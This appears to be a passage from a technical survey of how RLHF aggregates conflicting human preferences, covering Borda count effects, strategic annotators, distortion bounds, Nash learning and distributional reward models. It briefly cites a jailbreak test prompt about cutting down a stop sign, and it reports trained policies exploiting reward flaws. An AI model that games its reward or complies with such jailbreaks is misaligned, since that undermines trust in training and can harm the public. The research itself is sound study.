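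Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it is worth 10. Mentioning the grant then has a positive average value of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. But 80% of customers vote against it, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the response without it a reward higher by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

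A simple majority would have made the same choice, so this example doesn't show a defect specific to the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which no group is a majority. Three equally common types of annotator value a short, a medium and a long summary as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
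| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary ranks last by average reward but first by Borda count, assuming each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with the values shown. It wins just 50.3% of votes against either rival, so its fitted score is about 0.01 higher. The main loss is the real difference of 0.33 in average reward, which almost disappears from the fitted scores. The reversal would be large if annotators chose more decisively. If everyone always picked the summary they valued more, medium would win two thirds of the votes against each rival, while the average rewards stayed the same.

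The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer put in the pool. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of annotator value three responses like this.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the pool and response 3 makes up 2% of it, response 2 has the highest Borda count, in agreement with average reward. If response 3 makes up 4%, response 1 has the highest Borda count. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not help. Responses 1 and 2 split the vote almost evenly when compared directly, but response 1 beats response 3 57% of the time and response 2 beats it only 52% of the time, so each extra comparison with response 3 helps response 1 more. Response 1 overtakes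 response 2 when response 3 reaches about 3.7% of the pool. Adding a few paraphrases of response 3 could be enough to cause this change, and Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce near-duplicates of an answer.

This example, too, relies on a near tie. To see whether such near ties are common in ordinary opinion, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, treated the answer options as responses, and estimated how much each political group valued each option. Changing the pool could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option in 136, or 9%. In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the pool's probability was enough to change the ranking. A question about buying an electric car shows the same pattern as the summaries. The Borda count favoured the third of four options, which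 was the second or third choice of every group, while average reward favoured "not at all likely". These are survey answers with rewards inferred from a formula, so the rate for chatbot responses could be quite different.

The Borda count can also err by disagreeing with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population in which annotators always choose the response they value more. The majority and the average agree on every pair, but the Borda count disagrees with both.

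| | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

X beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%, and its average reward is more than twice that of Y. But Y still ranks above X because it beats Z, a weak option, by 90% to 10%.

### The incentive to misreport

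The 60% who love X in that table could put X first by voting tactically. If a third of them voted for Z whenever they saw Y against Z, Y's share of those votes would fall from 90% to 70% and its Borda count would fall to 0.53, below X's. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count is vulnerable to this kind of tactic, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning has the same weakness.

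Replacing the Borda count with average reward would not remove the incentive to misreport. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a method that estimates a separate reward for each annotator and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce the resulting policy's average value almost to nothing by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody else cares about. They call a method strategyproof if honest reporting is always each annotator's best option. They prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method must sometimes achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average value. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed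 options.

Their own method still leaves annotators with a small incentive to lie. It takes the median of the annotators' estimated reward parameters, which one extreme report can hardly change, and under additional assumptions the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more data.

Annotators could gain by exploiting the Borda count, but this does not show that they do. An annotator would have to guess which responses are close rivals and then be shown the right pairs. A contractor judging random pairs for an hourly wage has little reason to try. An organised group rating a public chatbot's answers about the group's own cause has more reason to try and a better chance of succeeding.

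### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even a better algorithm cannot recover average reward from the same votes. Their example uses two populations, each split into equal halves that compare response 2 with response 1. Response 1 is worth 0 to everyone.

| | Value of response 2 to one half | Value to the other half | Average | Votes for response 2 |
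|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

Response 2 is better on average in the first population and worse in the second. The votes are the same in both, so any algorithm that learns from them will give the same answer for both populations and be wrong about one.

These annotators always choose the response they value more, so their votes don't show how much more they value it. Bradley-Terry annotators choose more consistently when the difference in reward is large, but their combined votes still don't determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose that a fifth of annotators value response 2 more highly by 5, and the rest value it less by about 0.504. Response 2 wins half the votes and leads by about 0.6 on average. If every sign is reversed, it still wins half the votes but trails by about 0.6. The vote share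 is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$, where $\Delta_u$ is annotator $u$'s difference in reward, whereas the developer wants the average of $\Delta_u$. Since $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, the strongest preferences affect the vote share less than in proportion to their size. Shirali and colleagues prove that votes can't determine which response has the higher average reward under any continuous relation between rewards and choices, given at least two responses and two types of annotator.

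Knowing a little about who voted helps. The vote share is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference. DPO in effect drops the variance term. Practical estimators cannot learn that variance from anonymous votes, but they can if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same annotator, and two per annotator will do. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct the DPO loss. In a small synthetic test, the corrected policy favoured the responses with the highest average reward, and ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them.

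A developer who can get a vote from every type of annotator on every pair can do better still. For Bradley-Terry annotators, the odds that all of them prefer response 2, against all of them preferring response 1, are

$$\prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

which is exactly the quantity that average reward requires. So a loss computed only on unanimous pairs aims at the right target. The price is that it throws away every split vote. With more than three types, Shirali and colleagues show, no loss that trains the policy directly can use the split votes and still be sure of reaching the best policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their scores.

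The unanimous-pairs loss was tested on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model trained on anonymous votes agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test cases, while the loss that used every type's vote reached 93.9%. For policies trained directly, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. These gains are modest, and the standard reward model's high agreement despite the annotators' opposed preferences is some reassurance for anyone who uses a single reward.

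### Distortion

Agreement rates do not measure how much value is lost when a policy makes a wrong choice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Suppose every annotator's values lie between 0 and 1. The distortion of a training method is the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, while a distortion of 3 means the method may achieve only a third of the attainable average value, even with unlimited data.

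They assume that each annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(y)-u(y')))$. The constant $\gamma$ measures how decisive annotators are. All the bounds are built from one number,

$$\rho = \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point divided by its average slope between 0 and $\gamma$. If the curve were a straight line, $\rho$ would be 1, and vote shares would reveal average values.

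When each annotator supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $\rho$. The proof uses a population like those in the previous section. A small minority values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and each of the others at a small positive amount. With the right group sizes, every vote splits 50/50, so no method can identify the special response, even though its average value is $\rho$ times that of any other.

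For standard training with no limit on how far the policy may move, the distortion is always greater than $\rho$ and at most $\rho^2$. For large $\gamma$, it is at least about $\gamma$, or twice $\rho$.

| $\gamma$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, $\rho$ | Upper bound for standard training, $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
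| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators become more reliable, because inconsistencies in their choices help show how strongly they prefer one option to another. If an annotator always chooses the same option, we can tell that they prefer it, but not by how much.

Developers limit how far training can move the policy from its starting point, which can make the problem much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses, here called the favourite, the fallback and the oddity. Nearly everyone values the favourite at 1, the fallback at $1/\gamma$ and the oddity at 0. A tiny minority, a share of order $e^{-\gamma}$, cares only about the oddity. Most comparisons in the pool are against the favourite, and with the right group sizes the oddity loses to it slightly less often than the fallback does, so the oddity gets the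 higher score of the two. This matters because the starting policy almost never produces the favourite, and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training therefore moves the policy towards the oddity, which almost nobody wants. The distortion grows exponentially with $\gamma$, and if the developer chooses the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, it has no upper bound for any value of $\gamma$.

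The construction needs a pool of compared responses distributed very differently from the starting policy. Developers often sample these responses from a model close to the starting policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did, and the exponential result does not apply in that case. It is not known how bad standard training can be when the pool's distribution matches the starting policy exactly. Gölz and colleagues give only the lower bound of about $\gamma$.

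### Nash learning from human feedback

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, does meet the best possible guarantee. It trains a preference model to predict the vote share between two responses, rather than scoring each response individually. It then looks for a policy that, in the words of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), "wins on average against any opponent".

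Nash learning sets up a game between two players. Each chooses a policy, each policy produces a response, and a random annotator picks the winner. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other, because the game treats both players alike. If one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium without a penalty is to produce it every time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the policy has to randomise when there is no such response. For example, three equal groups might rank three responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. A then beats B by two to one, as B does C and C does A. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and leaves the starting policy unchanged, while Nash learning produces each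 a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the Nash policy's distortion is at most $\rho$ for any population, pool and limit on movement from the starting policy. This is because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value, and a win rate of one half limits how far apart two policies' average values can be. The corresponding proof for standard training has to use the pool as an intermediate step, which introduces a second factor of $\rho$.

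The method with the better guarantee does not always give the better answer. The table shows the results of both methods on the examples above, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

| Example | Highest average reward | Standard training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | Mention it | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Summaries | Short or long | Medium | Medium |
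| Responses 1 to 3, with response 3 at 4% of the pool | Response 2 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
| Responses X, Y and Z | X | Y | X |

Nash learning fixes the two cases in which weak or over-represented opponents distorted the Borda count. It does not help the low-income students, because a response that 80% of annotators prefer wins the game outright. A 40% minority also gets nothing when there are only two responses, unless the penalty stops the policy from always choosing the majority's response.

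### Guarantees for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses the case where the majority outvotes a group. Chatbots with user accounts have some information about each user, so they need not give everyone the same distribution over responses. A developer could run Nash learning on each group if the groups did not overlap. But people belong to several groups at once, and $K$ overlapping groups can create as many as $2^K$ combinations, most with very little data.

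The algorithm keeps a distribution over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted mix of their groups' distributions. After a user makes a comparison, it updates the distributions and weights of that user's groups. With one comparison per user, it approaches the same bound $\rho$ for every group at once. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more. If the members of a group share a favourite response, and the limit on movement allows the policy to produce it, that group's distortion approaches 1 regardless of how decisive its members are.

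They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by such things as age and coffee expertise. They converted each person's ratings into a single comparison for training and used held-out ratings to measure the value of the result. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population's pooled votes. Nash learning therefore served that group worse than choosing among the four coffees at random, which required no training and scored 1.12. In a parallel study, a language model playing various personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-off group's distortion was 1.07 for the new algorithm, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice, which scored poorly because two of the six explanations were false.

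Both studies used perfectly decisive annotators, for whom $\rho$ is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. Even so, one measured distortion was only 1.28, which is a reason not to treat worst-case bounds as forecasts. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after some exposure to the data, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other groups. The algorithm also avoids the problem of hidden context by requiring that context as input: it needs to know every user's groups, both in training and afterwards.

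### When a single score is good enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which a single score ranks responses correctly. Each annotator's value for a response is the average value plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for all of them, then, apart from some unusual distributions, the Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by average reward. This is because, of any two responses, the one with the higher average is at least as likely as the other to beat any third response, and more likely to beat the other than to lose to it, so its Borda count is higher.

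Random slips and large collections of small, unrelated tastes both fit this condition fairly well. The summaries violate it because opinions about the short and long versions vary widely while everyone gives the medium one the same value, and because the people who love one extreme dislike the other. A developer should therefore worry less about how much annotators disagree than about whether some responses divide them more than others. A developer who suspects this can then estimate a spread of values for each response, as distributional preference learning does.

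Average reward lets people with extreme values outweigh everyone else, whereas the Borda count limits anyone's influence to a percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme values could be dangerous. Average reward is also hard to measure. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the only evidence that someone cares a lot is that they choose consistently, so a careless annotator with a great deal at stake would look indifferent. Shirali and colleagues, who argue for the average, agree that the choice of rule is a social and political question and not purely a technical one.

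Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend current practice by a different standard. They ask why RLHF works so well if its voting rule fails the usual tests, such as always choosing a response that beats every other by majority. They answer that developers usually collect only one label per pair, so the recorded vote share is always 0 or 1 and a response's Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beat. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, a response that beat all the others will therefore score highest, and the scores will recover the full ranking if the labels form one.

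The theorem is correct, but it concerns the recorded labels. Suppose a response would beat each of three rivals by 60% to 40% in the population, and a different random annotator judges each pair. The response will win all three recorded comparisons only 22% of the time. In the other 78% of cases, the reward model reproduces at least one result that most people would have voted against. Training across many prompts may average out some of this sampling noise, but the model then recovers the vote share, and with it the Borda count.

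Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who collect several votes per pair take the majority label before fitting the model. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat by majority. With enough votes on every pair, this rule always finds the majority's winner, which gives a principled reason for a step that many developers already take to remove noise. Using majority labels would put X ahead of Y in the example above, but it would also record the 80% vote against mentioning the Pell Grant as if it were unanimous.

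## Giving each response a distribution of scores

Ranking responses by a single score can give the wrong order when some responses divide annotators more than others. An obvious fix is to learn the spread of scores for each response as well as the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and called it distributional preference learning. Several later reward models use the same idea.

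### Two versions of the method

In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for each response, and treats the response's score as a draw from the normal distribution with those parameters. The predicted vote share of one response over another is the chance that its draw is the higher, when the two draws are independent. If the annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

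$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_w)-\mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{s(y_w)^2+s(y_l)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

A response's spread can be inferred from votes because a divisive response does unusually well against strong rivals and unusually badly against weak ones. For example, if a weak response has mean −1 and a strong one has mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, the strong one wins 92% of votes between them. A third response with mean 0 and the same standard deviation would beat the weak one 76% of the time and the strong one 24%. With a standard deviation of 3, it would beat the weak one 62% of the time and the strong one 38%. A Bradley-Terry model that matched 62% and 38% would predict that the strong response beats the weak one only 73% of the time, not 92%, so it cannot fit all three win rates.

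The categorical version does without the bell curve. The network gives each response probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ for ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\Big[\sum_{i>j} p_i(y_w)\,p_j(y_l) + \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i(y_w)\,p_i(y_l)\Big].$$

This version can put one peak at each end for a response that half of annotators love and half hate.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrowed r-squared from regression:

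$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the responses' average scores, and the denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each response's distribution. A value of 1 means that the text explains all the variation in scores. A value of 0.53 means that the text explains 53% of it, with the rest attributed to hidden context.

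### Disagreement and lack of data

A wide distribution can mean that people value a response differently (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the developer has too little data to know how they value it (epistemic uncertainty). More comparisons reduce epistemic uncertainty, but if thousands of people have judged a joke and half of them hated it, its distribution will stay wide however many more comparisons are collected. Distributional preference learning aims to capture only aleatoric uncertainty.

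Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires other methods. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares some of them, such as training several reward models and seeing where their scores differ, and classifies the mean-and-variance models separately, as models of noise in the judgements. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) likewise distinguishes a reward's variance from a Bayesian reward model's uncertainty over its parameters.

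The learned spread still mixes persistent disagreement with random error, since hidden context includes an annotator's momentary lapses.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained both versions on the relabelled HH-RLHF data, in which the prompt does not reveal the criterion behind a label. For the mean-and-variance version, r-squared was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the hidden criterion, but an r-squared of 0.53 came from the combined labels in the first version and from the harmlessness labels alone in the second, so a value means little unless it is compared with the same version's values on other data.

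They then tried risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by the low end of their score distributions. They used the 0.01 quantile, the score a draw falls below only 1% of the time. One jailbreak in the test asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer has a higher mean score because it is more helpful, but its scores are also more spread out, so the refusal has the higher 0.01 quantile. The table gives results for models trained on the combined data. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test pairs on which a model favoured the response annotators found more helpful.

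| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, no risk aversion | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, no risk aversion | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result, 13.4%, is 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but helpfulness accuracy fell by two points. The improvement came entirely from the risk aversion, since without it both versions did worse than the standard model. The experiment only scored existing responses. A policy trained on such scores could learn to produce harmful responses to which the model wrongly gives a narrow spread.

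### Whom risk aversion protects

Ranking by a low quantile in effect gives a veto to the people who like a response least. In the jailbreak test, those people were judging harm. In the Pell Grant example, they are the 80% of customers who value the information at −1, while the other 20% value it at 10. Leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone, so a rule favours mentioning it only if that response gets a positive score.

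Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a family of such rules. They imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution of a response's score with a less favourable one, but pays a price, set by $\beta$, for moving away from the original. The worst the adversary can do is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

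For large $\beta$ this is the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes the lowest possible score. For a normal distribution it equals $\mu - s^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus a variance penalty, a formula developers already used as a rule of thumb. The rules give these scores for mentioning the Pell Grant.

| Rule | True distribution | Normal with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 |
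| Adversary, $\beta = 10$ | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Adversary, $\beta = 1$ | −0.78 | −8.5 |
| 0.01 quantile | −1 | −9.0 |

Strong risk aversion leaves the grant out. The normal approximation also produces scores far below −1, the lowest value that anyone places on the information, because it treats the high scores from the 20% as evidence of a long tail of low scores. Hahami and colleagues warn that variance penalties in general can have this problem. Their rule is meant for uncertainty about the reward model, where caution is easy to defend, but when the spread comes from disagreement, caution means siding with whoever objects.

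### Fixing the scale

Fang and colleagues later proved that, in the mean-and-variance version, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number changes no predicted vote, so comparisons cannot determine how large a spread is. This rescaling preserves a ranking by quantile, because it multiplies the quantiles by the same number, but it can change a ranking by variance penalty. For example, with $\beta = 1$, a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a penalized score of 0.5 and ranks above a response whose score is always 0. If both numbers are tripled, its penalized score falls to −1.5 and it ranks below that response.

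As with Bradley-Terry scores, each prompt's average score is arbitrary. Changing these averages would change r-squared when a developer computes it across prompts, which is another reason to treat it as a rough measure.

Their remedy is to add two coarse labels to each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher one $\tau_2$. If the response clears them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

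$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

If a response clears a threshold at 0 in 84% of cases and a threshold at 1 in 50%, its score distribution has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

Without these labels, the mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry. With them, a model trained on MultiPref reached 78% to 82% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3%, ahead of the two labelled versions with published scores, which reached 56.3% and 58.2%. The labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, so some of the gain may come from information about quality that the Bradley-Terry model did not have. It is also unclear how well a spread calibrated to one judge's labels measures disagreement between people.

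Other successors changed the shape of the distribution. Hahami and colleagues describe two models. Dorka's 2024 model learns a distribution that can have several peaks and trains the policy on its lower quantiles. A 2025 model by Sun and colleagues penalises the policy for uncertain rewards.

### PRISM, a mixture of Gaussians

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to represent taste and uncertainty separately. Their reward model, which is unrelated to the PRISM collection of chatbot conversations, gives each response a mixture of normal (Gaussian) distributions. Each component is an "expert" with its own mean and standard deviation. The means are meant to capture different tastes, such as a liking for humour or for caution, and the standard deviations are meant to capture uncertainty.

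Training has two stages, both on top of a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The first stage trains the experts on pairwise comparisons with equal weights. Expert $k$ predicts the vote share

$$P_k \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\mu_k(y_w)-\mu_k(y_l)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(s_k(y_w)^2+s_k(y_l)^2\big)}}\right).$$

If an expert gives the responses in a comparison large standard deviations, it predicts close to 50%, and training on that comparison changes its means little. Experts can therefore specialise in the comparisons they predict well. The second stage freezes the experts and trains a router, a small network that takes the prompt and any added context as input and sets how much weight each expert gets.

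The closest earlier model is *MiCRo* (2025), a mixture of Bradley-Terry models whose weights also depend on the context. The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single Bradley-Terry score | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, by attribute | 76.3% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| RewardBench | 89.9% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench | 68.6% | 70.8% | 72.9% |

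RPR is a synthetic dataset in which each pair comes with a criterion, and a different criterion reverses the preference. We can learn little about score distributions from the large gap on RPR, because PRISM and MiCRo trained with these criteria and the single-score model did not. PRISM gained 0.8 to 2.1 points over MiCRo.

Zhou and colleagues also used PRISM to train three policies. The policies' win rates against reference answers stayed stable with PRISM, but with a single Bradley-Terry score they rose early and then collapsed, a sign that the policies were exploiting flaws in the reward. On Arena-Hard, a separate test, the policies scored 3.8, 6.6 and 20.2 with the full mixture; 3.1, 6.2 and 19.2 with only the weighted average of the experts' means; and 2.3, 4.1 and 19.1 with the single score. The spread seems to help, though the training algorithm still received one number per response.

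### Can PRISM separate taste from uncertainty?

There is some evidence that the experts learn different preferences. On RPR they split into groups with strongly opposed preferences, and without attribute labels some became better at judging humour and others at judging factual accuracy. But RPR's designers had built those opposed preferences into the dataset.

The evidence that the standard deviations measure uncertainty is weaker. They were 25% higher on average on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, which resembled the training data. A measure of unfamiliarity should be higher on RewardBench, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

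The training rule also makes the separation harder. Suppose an expert scores the rejected response 2 points above the chosen one. Raising the pair's combined variance from 0.18, the minimum in PRISM's settings, to 10 cuts the loss from about 2.1 to 1.2. Zhou and colleagues prove that a conflicting label always pushes the variance up, and describe this as the expert "admitting ignorance". But the conflict may come from an annotator who has a clear preference and disagrees with the expert. Another expert may learn that annotator's taste, but the votes don't guarantee it, because two opposed experts, one expert that gives both responses equal means, and one expert with a very large variance can all predict a 50/50 vote.

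### What separate score distributions leave out

Suppose half the annotators score response A at 2 and response B at 1, while the other half, who are harsher, score them at 0 and −1. Everyone prefers A by one point. The correct distribution for A is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and for B it is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Independent draws from these distributions produce four equally likely combinations, and B wins the one where A scores 0 and B scores 1. The predicted vote share for A is therefore 75%, but the true share is 100%.

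The same two distributions fit quite different populations.

| How the scores go together | Vote share for A |
|---|---|
| Those who score A high also score B high | 100% |
| The scores are unrelated | 75% |
| Those who score A high score B low | 50% |

Distributional preference learning fits its distributions to votes rather than scores, so a unanimous vote would push the two responses' distributions apart until they no longer overlapped. The distributions would then predict the vote correctly but would no longer describe how people value the responses.

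PRISM's second stage has the same difficulty, even though its experts could stand for the two groups. Its predicted vote share is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_k \sum_\ell \pi_k\, \pi_\ell\; P\big(r_k(y_w) > r_\ell(y_l)\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of expert $k$ and $r_k$ a draw from that expert's distribution. The sum includes cases in which one expert scores the chosen response and another scores the rejected one. Zhou and colleagues include them so that a preference can involve several criteria at once. But with one expert for each group above, equal weights and the smallest permitted standard deviation, the formula predicts 75% for A, while letting each expert judge both responses would give 99%. The experts are frozen by then, so the router can improve its prediction only by favouring one of two groups that agree. The first stage compares each expert's scores only with one another,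 so it does not even fix how one expert's scale lines up with another's. MiCRo avoids the problem because the same subpopulation judges both responses.

Correct vote shares would not be enough to recover rankings either. In the earlier example, one camp ranks three responses A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. If each annotator gives 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference, independent draws from the three score distributions predict every pairwise vote correctly, at 50%. But they also put B first a quarter of the time and last a quarter of the time, though every annotator ranks it second. A separate score distribution for each response therefore doesn't determine the distribution over rankings, because it omits the correlation between responses, meaning whether the people who like A also tend to like C.

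Psychometricians have long used models with correlated scores, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) recounts. The prediction for a pair depends on the variance of the difference between its scores,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_A - r_B) = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B),$$

and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that many combinations of variances and covariances give the same value. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that for normally distributed scores, pairwise votes can never determine the correlations, but asking people to choose the best of three responses can. In the two-camp example, nobody would choose B.

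On real data, a correlated model trained on best-of-three choices was little or no better than a model with one score per item at predicting people's choices between films, jokes and kinds of sushi from their other rankings. The correlated model was more useful for choosing a menu of two kinds of sushi. The single-score model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The correlated model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides diners but appeals to those who care less for tuna, and more people in the test group then found their favourite on the menu.

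## Plackett-Luce and Mallows, two probability models of a ranking

Separate score distributions for each response don't show whether people who like one response also tend to like another. A model that gives a probability to every complete ranking can include this information. Three responses have only 6 possible rankings, but nine have 362,880, which is far too many to estimate each probability separately, so a practical model has to compute them all from a few parameters. The two most widely used models are Plackett-Luce, in which an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, and Mallows, in which annotators' rankings differ by varying amounts from one central ranking.

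### Plackett-Luce: the best, then the best of the rest

Give each response a positive weight $w(y) = e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its score. The annotator picks a favourite, with probabilities proportional to the weights, sets it aside, picks a favourite from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until none are left. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

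$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{w(y_k)}{w(y_k) + w(y_{k+1}) + \dots + w(y_n)}.$$

Suppose responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. To produce the ranking B, A, C, the annotator must first pick B, which has probability 2/7, and then pick A over C, which has probability 4/5. The ranking therefore has probability 8/35, or about 23%. With only two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

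The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the rule for each choice in 1959. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a family of distributions over rankings and applied them to election votes. According to Marden (2017), *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, Plackett explained the simplest member, the one now in use, as a horse race. Each horse has a weight that gives its chance of winning. Once the winner is known, another horse's chance of coming second is its chance of winning a race among the remaining horses. The most complex member can describe any distribution over rankings, but it has $n!-1$ parameters for $n$ items, which is 362,879 parameters for nine responses.

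Adding Gumbel noise to every score and sorting the responses by the results also produces a Plackett-Luce ranking, as *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) notes. The noise is independent for each response, so Plackett-Luce, like separate score distributions, cannot represent a correlation between liking A and liking C.

### The odds between two responses

Luce's rule implies that the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on which other responses are available. If A is four times as likely as C to be chosen from a set of three, it is also four times as likely when A and C are the only options. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

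Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* why Luce's rule is doubtful for text. Suppose a chatbot has to guess someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should divide the cat lovers' half between "cat" and "feline" and leave "dog" with the other half. Luce's rule instead gives each option a third if all three have equal weights.

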